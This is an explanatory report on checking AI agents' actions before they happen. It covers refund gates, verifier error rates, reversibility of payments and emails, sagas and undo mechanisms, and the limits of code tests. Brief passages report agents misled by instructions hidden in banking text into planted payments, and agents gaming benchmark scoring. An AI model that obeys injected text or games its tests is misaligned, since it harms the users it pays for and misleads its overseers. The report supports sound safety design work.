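# Checking AI agents' irreversible actions outside software: what verifiers are needed and why they are hard to build

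## What a check before an action decides

Pre-action verification means checking what an AI agent is about to do before it does it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act, for example to look up an order, pay an invoice, book a truck or send an email. Software developers adopted agents early, and they already had compilers, automated tests and version control, which catch many of an agent's mistakes or let someone undo them. Payments and sent messages have far fewer such safeguards, and some are irreversible. Whether a comparable check is possible for these actions depends first on what it would have to decide.

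Anthropic defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and use of tools. It works in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts. On any turn of the loop, the model may issue a tool call, which consists of a function's name and arguments, and ordinary software then runs that function. Many tool calls only read something, so *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates tools for perceiving and reasoning from tools for acting. An action is a step that changes the state, meaning things outside the agent such as the order database, a bank balance or the contents of a customer's inbox.

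*The Real Reason AI Agents “Work” in Software*, a personal blog post by kanaria007, works through a refund example in code. A customer reports on 9 February that goods delivered on 3 February arrived damaged. The goods cost 3,980 yen, and there is a photo. The agent reads this information and proposes a refund call with the order number, the amount and a reason code. Before any money moves, the call waits at a gate, the point in the system where a proposed action stops until a verifier has judged it. The verifier is a separate component from the agent, written in a few dozen lines of Python, that compares the proposal with the order record and the shop's rules. There must be no open chargeback (a reversal through the card issuer), the amount must not exceed what the shop has yet to refund, the request must come within 14 days of delivery, and there must be some evidence of the damage. The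 call goes on to the payment system only if all these conditions are met.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) calls a check "verification" only if the verdict comes from a component other than the one that proposed the action, and the agent must follow that verdict. Asking the agent whether it is sure meets neither condition.

### Four questions about one refund

The refund above passes the check, but it is less clear whether it is right. That depends on its form, permission, effect and intent, which need different evidence.

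The form of a proposed call is easy to check, including whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are of the right type, and whether the order number belongs to an order. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a harness for an in-car assistant with 25 small deterministic checks. One rejects any argument that the tool's declaration does not list. Another looks up every identifier in a proposed call among those that earlier tool results returned, which would catch an invented order number as well as an invented destination. Such checks take little compute and leave little room for dispute, but they settle very little about whether the action should go ahead.

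Permission asks whether the organisation's rules allow the action, and many tools do nothing to enforce those rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The tool for cancelling a reservation there will cancel one that the fare rules protect, so long as the call is well formed. With an inexpensive model as the agent, 78% of the failures they observed left the database wrong without an error from any tool. That is a silent failure: the action takes effect wrongly and nothing signals it. Their remedy was a set of short programs that read the proposed call and the current database and return "allow" or "reject". ("Gate" is their name for such a program, a narrower use of the word than the one above, since a verifier at a gate could also be a second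 model or a person.)

To judge an action's effect, a verifier has to predict what the call will do. Suppose the shop's refund tool also closes the order, which releases the replacement that a colleague set aside. Neither effect appears in the call. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) defines a silent failure as an action that takes effect, but whose realised effect $R$ differs from the target state $T$. In a test bench, the researcher fixes $T$ beforehand, but the shop has only an unwritten expectation of what refunds normally do.

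Another thing to check is intent, meaning whether the responsible person wanted this action. In the refund example, suppose the customer wrote that her kettle arrived cracked and asked the shop to send another by Saturday. The shop lets the customer choose between a refund and a replacement, so her wish decides which action is right. The agent misreads her message and proposes the refund of 3,980 yen. The call is well formed, and the date, photo and amount satisfy every rule, but the action is wrong. This verifier could not catch the error however carefully it was written, because the fields it reads hold the same values as if she had asked for her money back, and a fixed program returns the same verdict on the same inputs. The shop could add a field for the chosen remedy, but a person or model would have to fill it in from her message and might misread her at that step.

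Benchmarks show this gap too, though only in glimpses. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, turned written policies into automatic checks and tried them on simulated banking tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The checks stopped every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 combinations of task and attack, however, the agent made the planted payment to a payee already in the account's history. The policy permits such payments; the user had not asked for one. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a hard rule that no agent may change a record before a verification step succeeds. None of 467 changes broke it, against 4.3% without the rule. Yet the agent still completed only 49% of its tasks, about the same as before. (Some of those failures may well be things the agent left undone, so the figure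 does not count permitted-but-wrong actions as such.)

A system can replace the question of what the user intended with one that a program can answer. Where the policy requires consent, the in-car harness searches the conversation for a question about the user's intention that the user affirmed. This is better than guessing, but a "yes" covers only what the question described. If the agent asked the kettle customer "Shall I sort this out for you?" and she said yes, her answer is on record, but a refund is outside the scope of consent, the set of actions her approval covers.

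*KAIJU* (2026) specifies a gate with four variables, one of which is called "intent". The name can be misleading, because the variable is an integer set by who or what started the task: 0 for a routine scheduler, 1 for a human operator and 2 for an explicit override. That is useful information about authority, so this report classes it under permission, but it doesn't show whether the customer wanted money or a kettle. Althoubi states the limit more plainly, leaving the correctness of the intended change out of scope.

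### Permissions, graders, rewards and audits

An access permission fixes in advance which tools and data an agent may use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, lists such permissions for Anthropic's Claude separately from confirmations before high-risk actions such as purchases. An agent with permission to issue refunds can issue any refund, and only a check on the individual call can treat one of them, such as the refund for the kettle, differently.

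A benchmark grader judges individual cases using an answer key. The grader in τ²-bench inspects the final database after the run and has information about the correct outcome. Reddy and colleagues deliberately withheld that information from their gates, which read only operational records that the agent could also read. A shop has no answer key for today's tickets, so a grader that is always right is no evidence that anyone could build an equally good gate for the same task.

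In training, a reward signal is a score that developers use to adjust a model, so that it becomes more or less likely to act in a similar way later. It may produce an agent that misreads fewer customers. It does not hold back the refund that is waiting now. (Afoud and Wu point out that people who train models also call this "verification", which confuses the literature a good deal.)

Auditors review an action after it happens, so unlike a gate, they can use evidence that did not exist at the time, such as the customer's angry second email. But repair begins only when somebody notices an error, as Althoubi argues, and a silent failure gives nobody a reason to look. The shop might still recover the money from a refund, but other actions vary a great deal in how far they can be undone.

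### Verdicts and mistakes

A verifier can admit an action, refuse it, or abstain for lack of evidence. In kanaria007's refund code, the verifier abstains if a photo is missing or the delivery date is unknown, and the agent then has to ask for the missing material and stop. Althoubi uses "abstain" in almost the opposite sense. The verifier withholds judgement and the action goes ahead, perhaps with a warning. That is tolerable for a computer command that will probably fail with a readable error message. For an irreversible action, it would admit whatever the verifier could not assess, so abstaining has to mean that the action waits for more evidence or someone else's decision.

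The same choice between allowing and blocking an action comes up when the verifier breaks. Reddy and colleagues let the call through if a check crashes, to avoid needless refusals, and the in-car harness likewise ignores a crashed check. This lowers a benchmark score by a point or two, but with a payment system, a bug that crashed the check would let a payment through unchecked.

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake: letting a wrong action through (a false admit) or stopping a right one (a false block). Reddy and colleagues audited their candidate checks for false blocks by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. The check on cancellations was right all 161 times it fired, but the check on baggage allowances was wrong 40 of the 42 times it fired. Both were deterministic programs written from the same policy, so a deterministic check can still be wrong, and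 it will repeat the same error whenever it gets the same input.

False blocks matter more when wrong actions are rarer. If 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are wrong, a gate that stops 90% of wrong actions and 1% of right ones would block, on average, 9 wrong actions and about 100 right ones.

| | Gate stops it | Gate lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Right action | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

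One wrong action gets through. The gate makes about 109 stops, and only 9 of them, or 8%, are correct. In general, if $p$ is the share of actions that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong ones that the gate stops and $f$ the share of right ones that it stops, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand, the term with $f$ dominates. Raising $c$ from 90% to 100% lifts the share of correct blocks only from 8% to 9%. Cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.1% lifts it to 47%. (A higher $c$ still matters for its own sake, since it removes the one wrong action that got through, and if that action was a large transfer it may outweigh a hundred delays.)

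In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this arithmetic to alarms for computer break-ins. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an attack. Even a detector that caught every trace would have to raise false alarms on only about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He expected operators to start ignoring an alarm that was wrong half the time, but his evidence came from power stations and paper mills because nobody had tested this in computer security.

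Precision figures from benchmarks do not carry over to deployment. Althoubi's verifier for computer commands blocks 95.8% of invalid commands and 10% of valid ones, and 97.5% of its blocks are correct. But four fifths of the commands in the test set are invalid by design. If one command in a thousand were invalid, the same two rates would make about 1% of its blocks correct. Predicting how a verifier will perform in a shop therefore requires an estimate of how often the shop's agent is wrong, which a benchmark full of provoked errors cannot provide.

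### Where agents act

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, provides the best public figures on what agents do. It draws on 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of them, and customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce for a few percent each at most. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible, and the paper gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

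Those numbers are reassuring, but they come from a single provider and cover late 2025 to early 2026. A Claude model assigned the labels, and when Anthropic's researchers checked them by hand, they found that the model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. The researchers could see each call with its context, but they could not link calls into whole sessions or see any review that a customer had added downstream. They also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the financial trades in the sample may never have reached a market.

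The 0.8% is also a share of all tool calls, including those that only read. The share among calls that change something must be higher, but the study does not give it. Because the study sampled by call, a coding agent that edits files 200 times counts forty times as much as a refund agent that finishes in five calls. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

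Stein instead counted the tools that developers publish for agents to use and found a similar concentration. Of 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software, 67% served software development. The servers offering such tools accounted for 90% of downloads, though a download does not prove that an agent called the tool. Over 16 months, the share of use going to tools that act, rather than perceive or reason, rose from 27% to 65%.

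General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove that rise, and they make actions harder for a gate to check. A refund call specifies an order and an amount, and a verifier can compare both with the records. When an agent issues the same refund by clicking a button on a web page, the tool call may contain little more than the position of the click, so the verifier has to identify the action as a refund before it can check whether the refund is right.

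## When an action cannot be undone

An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state in time and at acceptable cost, even if restoring it is possible in principle. For example, a shop that refunds 3,980 yen by mistake could sue the customer for the money, but a lawyer would cost more than the refund, so the refund is irreversible in practice. Classifying an action therefore requires stating what can be restored, who can restore it, what that would cost and how long it will remain possible.

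Restoring a state returns things to how they were before. Compensation is weaker because a second action offsets the first without erasing it, as when a correction notice follows a wrong letter. The University of Washington's *Compensating Transactions*, a page of course notes, gives annulling a marriage as an example of compensation, and firing a missile as an action that cannot be fully compensated for. Neither remedy works for some losses. A colleague who has read a salary list sent by mistake still knows what everyone earns after the sender apologises. Lost trust may never return, and no payment can bring back a patient killed by the wrong drug.

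The table applies these criteria to some common actions. For payments, it follows *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, a post on a financial technology blog, and leaves out the legal rules on recovery.

| Action | What comes back | Who has to act | Cost | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit (saving a version of some code) | The earlier version, exactly | Any developer with a copy | Seconds | The last copy disappears |
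| Deleted database, with a backup | Everything up to the last backup | An administrator | Some downtime | The backup expires |
| Deleted database, no backup | Whatever staff can re-enter from other records | Staff | Possibly weeks of work | Those records disappear |
| Card purchase | Often the money | The cardholder's bank | A dispute | Days to months later |
| Wire transfer | Sometimes the money | The banks, often the recipient too | A difficult recall | The recipient moves the money |
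| Blockchain transfer | Nothing, unless the recipient returns it | The recipient | Whatever the recipient asks | The network confirms it |
| Sent email | Nothing, once someone has read it | Nobody | None would suffice | It leaves the outbox |
| Destroyed stock | Equivalent goods, if anyone sells them | A supplier | The price and the wait | Supply ends |

Even the git commit is easy to reverse only while it stays on the developer's machine. If she publishes a commit that contains a password, she can restore the earlier file with git, but strangers may already have copied the password.

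"Destructive" and "irreversible" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Deleting a database that has a good backup is destructive but reversible. Emailing a customer list to the wrong company destroys nothing but is irreversible. A gate that blocked every call with "delete" in its name and allowed every call with "send" would block the harmless deletion and allow the harmful email.

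Whether an action can be undone also depends partly on what somebody did beforehand. The command to delete a database is the same with or without a backup, so a verifier can't tell from the command alone whether the deletion is reversible. It has to check whether a recent backup exists and, ideally, whether anyone has successfully restored from it.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a proposed action is wrong with probability $p$, a wrong action causes an unrecoverable loss $U$, and a review costs $c$. Skipping the review then costs $pU$ on average, so an agent should act without one only if

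$$p \times U < c$$

For example, a payment might be 50,000 and a review might cost 20. If the payer would recover 95% of a wrong payment, $U$ is 2,500 and $p$ can be as high as 20/2,500, or 0.8%. If the payer would recover nothing, $U$ is 50,000 and the limit falls to 0.04%. An agent that gets one payment in 500 (0.2%) wrong could therefore make the recoverable payment without a review but would need one for the unrecoverable payment.

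These are averages, so "95% recoverable" can describe two different situations. The payer may reliably get back all but 2,500, or may get back everything in 19 cases out of 20 and nothing in the other. $U$ is the same in both, but a small firm might not survive losing the whole payment.

The formula also assumes that a review catches every mistake. If reviewers catch only half, a review saves half of $pU$, and both limits double, to 1.6% and 0.08%. An operator with careless reviewers should therefore skip more reviews, even though the skipped payments are no safer than before.

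A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows $p$. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.04%, an operator would need to see about 7,500 payments in a row without an error, compared with about 370 for the 0.8% limit. These figures assume that the next payment resembles the earlier ones, that errors are independent, and that someone would have noticed an error. Silent failures undermine the last assumption, and if the model behind the agent changes, the whole record may no longer apply.

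A verifier could instead estimate the risk of each action separately. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, do something close to this for an agent that operates desktop software. Before each step that changes something, a vision-language model answers yes or no to whether the step should run now. The verifier blocks the step if the probability the model assigns to "no" reaches a threshold, and a block can send the task to a person. The researchers chose the threshold on test cases to balance wrong blocks against wrong passes. Under the rule above, though, the threshold for an action should be $c/U$, which is twenty times lower for the unrecoverable payment than for the recoverable one. A model would need very well calibrated probabilities to tell 0.04% from 0.8%, and checking that calibration would again take thousands of cases.

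$U$ is also hard to estimate, because operators tend to count only their own losses. If a clinic's agent emails a patient's test results to her employer, she may lose her job, and the clinic may lose her as a patient. Her loss belongs in $U$, but the clinic doesn't know how large it is and has little incentive to find out.

Small losses cause a different problem because they can add up unnoticed. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* describes an agent that pays online services a tiny sum each time it buys a price or other data. The agent can't tell a stale price from a fresh one, so it keeps paying. Every payment succeeds, and none is large enough to justify a review or breach a limit.

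According to the post, budgeting for losses, as finance managers do for fraud, works when the losses are independent, but an agent may repeat one mistake a thousand times before anyone notices. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 payouts of 50 each, with a 1% chance of error and no way to recover the money. For each payout $pU$ is 0.50, far below the 20 that a review costs. If the errors are independent, about ten payouts are wrong and the loss is about 500, while reviewing every payout would have cost 20,000. But if the 1% is the chance that the agent has misread the column of addresses, one error makes every payout wrong. The average loss is still 500, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing 50,000, which a single review of the column, costing 20, would prevent. So the rule works only if the operator applies it to the right unit, which here is the batch.

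### Lowering the stakes

An operator can also change the action so that a mistake does less damage, which leaves the verifier with less to decide. The simplest way is a spending cap. If an agent can pay at most 2,500 at a time, $p$ can again be as high as 0.8%, even if none of the money is ever recovered. But twenty payments of 2,500 add up to 50,000, so the operator also needs a cap per day or per payee.

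A delay keeps an action cancellable for a while, as when a mail program holds a message for thirty seconds before sending it. The delay prevents a mistake, rather than just postponing it, only if information that would change the verdict can arrive in that time and a person or program is checking for it. Such information might be a second email from the customer or a duplicate of the invoice.

With escrow, a third party holds the money until an agreed condition is met, typically delivery. The verifier no longer has to predict whether a supplier will deliver, but someone still has to check that the goods arrived and that they are what was ordered.

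Staged commitment means taking a small step first and using what it reveals. The post on payment rails gives an example in which an agent pays contractors in USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar that exists on several separate blockchains. The agent uses the right address but the wrong chain, where the recipient can't access the money. The amount is normal, the address is on the list of approved payees, and a dry run (a simulation of the transfer) passes because the transfer itself would succeed. A test transfer of one dollar could reveal the error if the agent then asks the recipient, through a separate and trusted channel, whether the dollar arrived. If no answer comes, the agent abstains from making the full payment. A single email can't be sent in part, but an agent can send a newsletter to ten subscribers before sending it to ten thousand.

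A test transfer confirms only the destination, not whether the contractor did the work or whether the amount is right. The post adds that a probe that passes when the real action would fail is worse than no probe, because it creates false confidence. It also says the method gives no protection if someone has classified an irreversible action as reversible.

### Undoing a half-booked trip

When a task has several steps, a failure halfway leaves some of them done. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed what became the standard way to clean up. They were worried about the speed of databases. A long transaction, such as a series of flight reservations with pauses for the customer's input, would lock records that other customers needed. They split it into short transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$ that each take effect at once, and gave every one except the last a compensating transaction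 $C_i$. The database system then guarantees that it will run either the full sequence

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$$

or, for some $j$ smaller than $n$, a partial sequence followed by its compensations in reverse order:

$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use the example of a trip with a flight, a hotel, a rental car and a confirmation email. Booked as a saga, with no car available, it would go like this:

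1. $T_1$ reserves a seat on the flight. The system notes that $C_1$ would cancel it.
2. $T_2$ reserves the hotel room, with $C_2$ as its cancellation.
3. $T_3$ tries to reserve a car and fails.
4. The system runs $C_2$ and then $C_1$, which cancels the hotel and then the flight.
5. $T_4$, the confirmation email, never runs.

The traveller is not left with a half-booked trip, but the earlier state is not fully restored. Suppose the flight had 40 reservations before $T_1$ and 41 after it, and three strangers then booked, bringing the total to 44. $C_1$ must subtract one, leaving 43. If it reset the count to 40, it would erase the strangers' bookings. Garcia-Molina and Salem give a similar example, and *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* makes it a requirement that undoing one transaction leave intact the effects of others that relied on it in the meantime.

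Other differences cost somebody money. The hotel may keep a cancellation fee. A passenger who wanted the last seat while the agent held it may have bought a more expensive ticket elsewhere, and no $C_i$ repays her. A cancellation can also fail, for example because the hotel's website is down, and then the system can only retry or call a person.

The email is the hardest step. If the agent had sent it first and then failed to book the car, it could only have compensated by sending a second email saying that the trip was off, and by then the traveller might have paid for a dog-sitter. Sending the email last solves this, because the last step needs no compensation. But only one step can come last, so if the trip also requires an irreversible payment, either the email or the payment has to go first, and the other may then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that no software sitting above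 the services can remove this problem. The services themselves would have to commit together, and ordinary mail servers and web services offer no way to do that.

For a verifier, the more important limitation is that a saga starts compensating only when a step fails or something aborts the task. If the agent books the whole trip for the wrong week, every step succeeds and no compensation runs.

### Undo for language-model agents

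In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to let language-model agents undo their actions. They argue that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would produce it, so the agent should act first and a person should check afterwards. They concede that for an audit report one might prefer to check the process. Acting first is tolerable only if someone can reverse the action or if the possible damage is small. The GoEX program, which executes the agent's calls, tries to ensure that one of these conditions holds.

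For files, GoEX relies on git. For databases, it can hold a transaction open until the user accepts it, which guarantees that the change can be fully undone but can keep other users waiting. It can also have the model write a reverse operation and test it on a small mock database. For web services, it looks for a suitable undo call in a table, and if there is none, the model writes one. The table then records whether the undo worked, on the principle that "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". One failed undo may be acceptable for an unwanted Slack message, but not for a wire transfer of 50,000. Patil and colleagues also let developers restrict the agent to calls that the developers know to be reversible.

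A sent email can't be undone, so GoEX limits the damage by limiting the agent's access. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only that service's credentials, so an agent asked to send a Slack message can't touch the bank account. This wouldn't prevent the error in the paper's opening example, where a user asks for an email to her boss and the agent sends something sensitive to the wrong person, because the agent would have the email credentials it needs. The paper contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence on how often the undo calls work.

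Later work has tried to fill these gaps, but it is still a small part of the field. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works in its corpus. *SagaLLM* (2025) extends sagas to groups of language-model agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM uses prompts to find the compensating call for each action and its inputs, and that the model may invent either. If so, the undo is itself an action that needs checking. A system must also decide when to undo an action. According to *POLAR* (2026), STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions taken and uses a severity score to decide whether to revert them. That seems workable where a fault shows up in such a score, but a refund to a customer who wanted a kettle probably would not show up there.

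The most useful measurements concern holding an action back instead of undoing it. In Atomix, someone classifies each tool in advance. Reversible actions, such as a hotel reservation, run at once and get a compensation if the task aborts. For an irreversible one, such as an email, the agent receives only a notice that the message is in the queue, and the message leaves when the whole task is ready to commit. Mohammadi and colleagues ran a task that ended in an email 500 times for each method, and each time made the task abort, for instance through a failed tool or a timeout. They then counted the emails that had gone out anyway:

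| Method | Emails sent in 500 aborted tasks |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation, as in a saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email correctly classified | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that were supposed to go out. Two older designs also had zero leaks, but needed more code for each tool. I would give the most weight to the third row of the table, where one wrong label brought back more than half of the leaks, because it confirms the blog post's warning about misclassification.

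Holding an action back works for emails because the agent rarely needs a reply to finish its task. It works less well for a ticket purchase when the agent needs the ticket number for its next step.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds outgoing actions in an outbox, and checks the task as a whole before releasing them. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and drafts a message to the team's chat channel. Each step looks routine. Cordon records which results derive from which, so its final check can find the path from the key to the channel and stop the message. On 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent did the damage every time, checks modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. Chen and colleagues built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's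 rules cover, so the perfect score is weak evidence about how it handles mistakes that no rule covers. Cordon can't roll back a message that has left the outbox either.

Holding an action back doesn't help when the agent can't tell whether it has already happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with simulated services. For example, an agent renews a subscription for 1,200 and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the software retries, the customer pays twice. Across 12 workflows, two small open models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. *UndoBench* then repeated those successful runs with a lost confirmation, and 46.7% succeeded, averaged over three recovery methods. Plain retrying duplicated the action in 53% of runs. A newer commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did no better, with duplicates in 66%.

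The remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. With keys, duplicate wire transfers fell from 35% of runs to none. When Sah and colleagues added support for keys to all 12 simulated services and reran the commercial models, duplicates disappeared and recovery rose to 97%. This fix required changing the services, which an agent's operator often doesn't control. Keys can also block legitimate requests. In this test the key depended only on the task and the contents of the call, so if a customer had asked for two identical gift cards, the second order would have looked like a repeat.

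Idempotency is also easy to confuse with reversibility. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) mentions a scheme that grades each action as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible, as if an action could be only one of these. A wire transfer with an idempotency key is both idempotent and irreversible, because repeating the request doesn't send the money again, but money sent to the wrong account can't be recalled.

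Undoing an action is even harder when one task touches several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) considers an agent that edits files, inserts rows in a database and calls a web service. Each of these systems keeps old versions in its own way, or keeps none. If other agents are writing to the same records, reverting one agent's work must not revert theirs. The paper proposes attaching one identifier to everything a task touches, but leaves open whether to undo a whole task or single calls, and when to let the agent repair the damage itself.

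None of these mechanisms establishes that an action is right. Atomix has a place to check this, a "pre-commit hook" that runs just before the queued email is sent and can still block it, but Mohammadi and colleagues leave the operator to supply the check.

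## How checks work for code, and where they stop

Before a change to a program reaches users, it usually passes through a series of checks, each of which catches some mistakes that the others miss. Suppose the shop from the refund example asks a coding agent to change its refund rules. The owner writes, "From 1 March, customers get 30 days instead of 14." She means goods delivered from 1 March onwards, but the agent thinks she means requests received from then on and edits the refund program that way. A customer whose lamp arrived on 10 February asks for a refund on 5 March, 23 days later. Under the owner's rule she would not get one, because the 14-day limit still applies to her lamp, but under the agent's version she would.

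### One change, from parser to rollback

The parser checks code first and rejects any text that breaks the grammar of the programming language, for example by leaving out a bracket. It does this reliably because the grammar defines what counts as a program. But it can't catch a deadline mistakenly written as 300 days instead of 30, because both are grammatical.

A type checker examines which kinds of value the program combines. In Python, subtracting the delivery date from today's date gives a duration, and comparing a duration with the plain number 30 is an error. The type checker reports this error before anyone runs the program. If the agent subtracted the order date instead of the delivery date, the type checker would report nothing, since both are dates.

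Tests run the program on cases for which somebody has written down the right answer. For example, a request on day 30 should succeed and one on day 31 should fail. Unlike grammar and type checks, tests can show that the program does what someone wanted, but only in the cases they include. If the agent also wrote the tests, they would be based on its own reading of "from 1 March" and would pass. Adding more tests does not necessarily make the checking better. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, describes a Meta system that generated test cases for Instagram. Of these, 75% built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% exercised code that existing tests had not reached. The system used such criteria to discard unhelpful tests before any engineer saw them.

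A sandbox is an isolated copy of the system. The agent can run the new refund program there on copied orders, with a dummy in place of the payment service, so no money moves. A separate check is still needed to judge whether the program worked correctly, and what the trial shows depends on how closely the copy matches the real system. If one live order in 5,000 has no delivery date and the copy contains no such order, the program may run perfectly in the sandbox but crash in the shop.

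In code review, a colleague reads the change and could ask the owner what "from 1 March" meant. Review is therefore the best chance to catch the misreading, if she notices that the phrase has two readings. It also takes the author's time. Bhati cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active time per change between sending it for review and submitting it. A second model could review the change instead, but Bhati asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes the change and another approves it.

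In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of real requests while the developers watch for trouble. This would expose the crash on orders with no delivery date, but the misread rule raises no error. If the shop gets 200 refund requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, the new version handles two a day. If the two readings of the rule give different answers for one request in 20, the first wrong refund comes after about ten days, and it looks like any other refund.

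A shop can usually roll back a program to its earlier version within minutes, but customers will still have any refunds the program has already paid out. The shop owns the program and can copy, test and restore it at will, which it can't do with the refunds.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests come closest of all these steps to deciding whether a change is right, so their quality matters. The best evidence on it comes from two audits of benchmarks for coding agents. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems drawn from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model has to fix the bug without seeing the tests, which come from the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem,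 and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests passed only solutions written in one particular way. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

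Used as a gate, these tests would produce false blocks by rejecting correct solutions. The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI picked, which a strong model kept failing. About 82 of those were faulty, so at least 16% of all 500 problems are. The sample would rarely include problems whose tests produce false admits, because a model would usually pass a test that accepts wrong solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline flagged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. This audit did find false admits: the engineers marked 9.4% of the tasks as having tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

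The developers who wrote these tests only wanted to confirm one fix, which they knew and could discuss with colleagues. The tests became a general standard when others reused them. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, and 18 said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. Some said existing tests had become the standard simply because they existed. The field may have no agreed standard for other qualities, such as how easy the code will be to maintain.

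Faulty tests do more damage when an agent can keep trying until it passes. Suppose each attempt is wrong with probability $q$, a share $a$ of wrong attempts pass the tests, and every right attempt passes. If attempts are independent, then

$$\text{share of accepted changes that are wrong} = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)}$$

If the tests miss one wrong attempt in ten and the agent retries until an attempt passes, an agent that is wrong 30% of the time ends up with 4% wrong changes. On a task so hard that 98% of its attempts are wrong, 83% of the accepted changes are wrong, so retrying mostly finds errors that the tests miss. An agent may also look for such gaps in the tests. SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long coding tasks cited by Bhati, reports that agents gamed the scoring in 13.8% of runs.

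### Valid as written

Coding agents also run commands and edit files directly, and these actions can do harm before any test runs. Althoubi's verifier checks whether these actions are valid as written, but not whether they are what the user wanted.

For commands, the verifier checks that the shell's own parser accepts the command, that the program it names exists on the machine, and that every option appears in that program's help text. Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from a hand-maintained collection of examples, then broke commands in four ways to get 1,986 invalid ones of each kind, for a total of 9,930 valid and invalid commands. The invalid commands had a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option, or an invalid short option.

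The syntax and program checks on their own caught half of the invalid commands, compared with 95.8% for all three checks, and blocked no valid ones. They are exact because they use the same parser and list of programs as the computer that will run the command. But Althoubi built the test set so that exactly half of the invalid commands had one of the two faults these checks detect, and real agents may make such mistakes more or less often. The third check caused all 198 false blocks, 10.0% of the valid commands, because it had failed to extract a real option from the help text. The invalid options in the test set were also missing from lists extracted from help texts, so this check may look better here than it would against independent labels.

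Real errors might look different. Althoubi tried 42 commands from a Claude model, and every one was valid. The command `rm -r orders`, which deletes the folder "orders", would also pass all three checks, even if the user meant to delete the one next to it.

The experiment on edits is more useful for designing actions. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and specified the correct result of each in advance. He then expressed each edit in several formats and changed the file slightly, as someone else might after the agent has read it. When he added one line above the target, every edit that used line numbers, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", failed, and 99.1% silently corrupted the file. Edits that identified a function by name changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases even when the file had not been altered, because two functions had the same name.

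Edits that quote the text they replace were much safer. If the quoted text was no longer there, the edit failed with an error and left the file unchanged. But exact quotation succeeded in only 17.6% of the disturbed cases. Looser matching raised that to 97.7%, with silent errors in the other 2.3%. Althoubi's method accepts a loose match only if it is close and clearly better than the next-best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only about half of the disturbed edits.

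This suggests that an action should include facts that would reveal a mistake in it. A payment order that contains only an account number is like a code edit that specifies only a line number. If the order also names the payee and the invoice, a verifier can check these details against the records, and a stale account number is more likely to lead to a refusal than a wrong payment.

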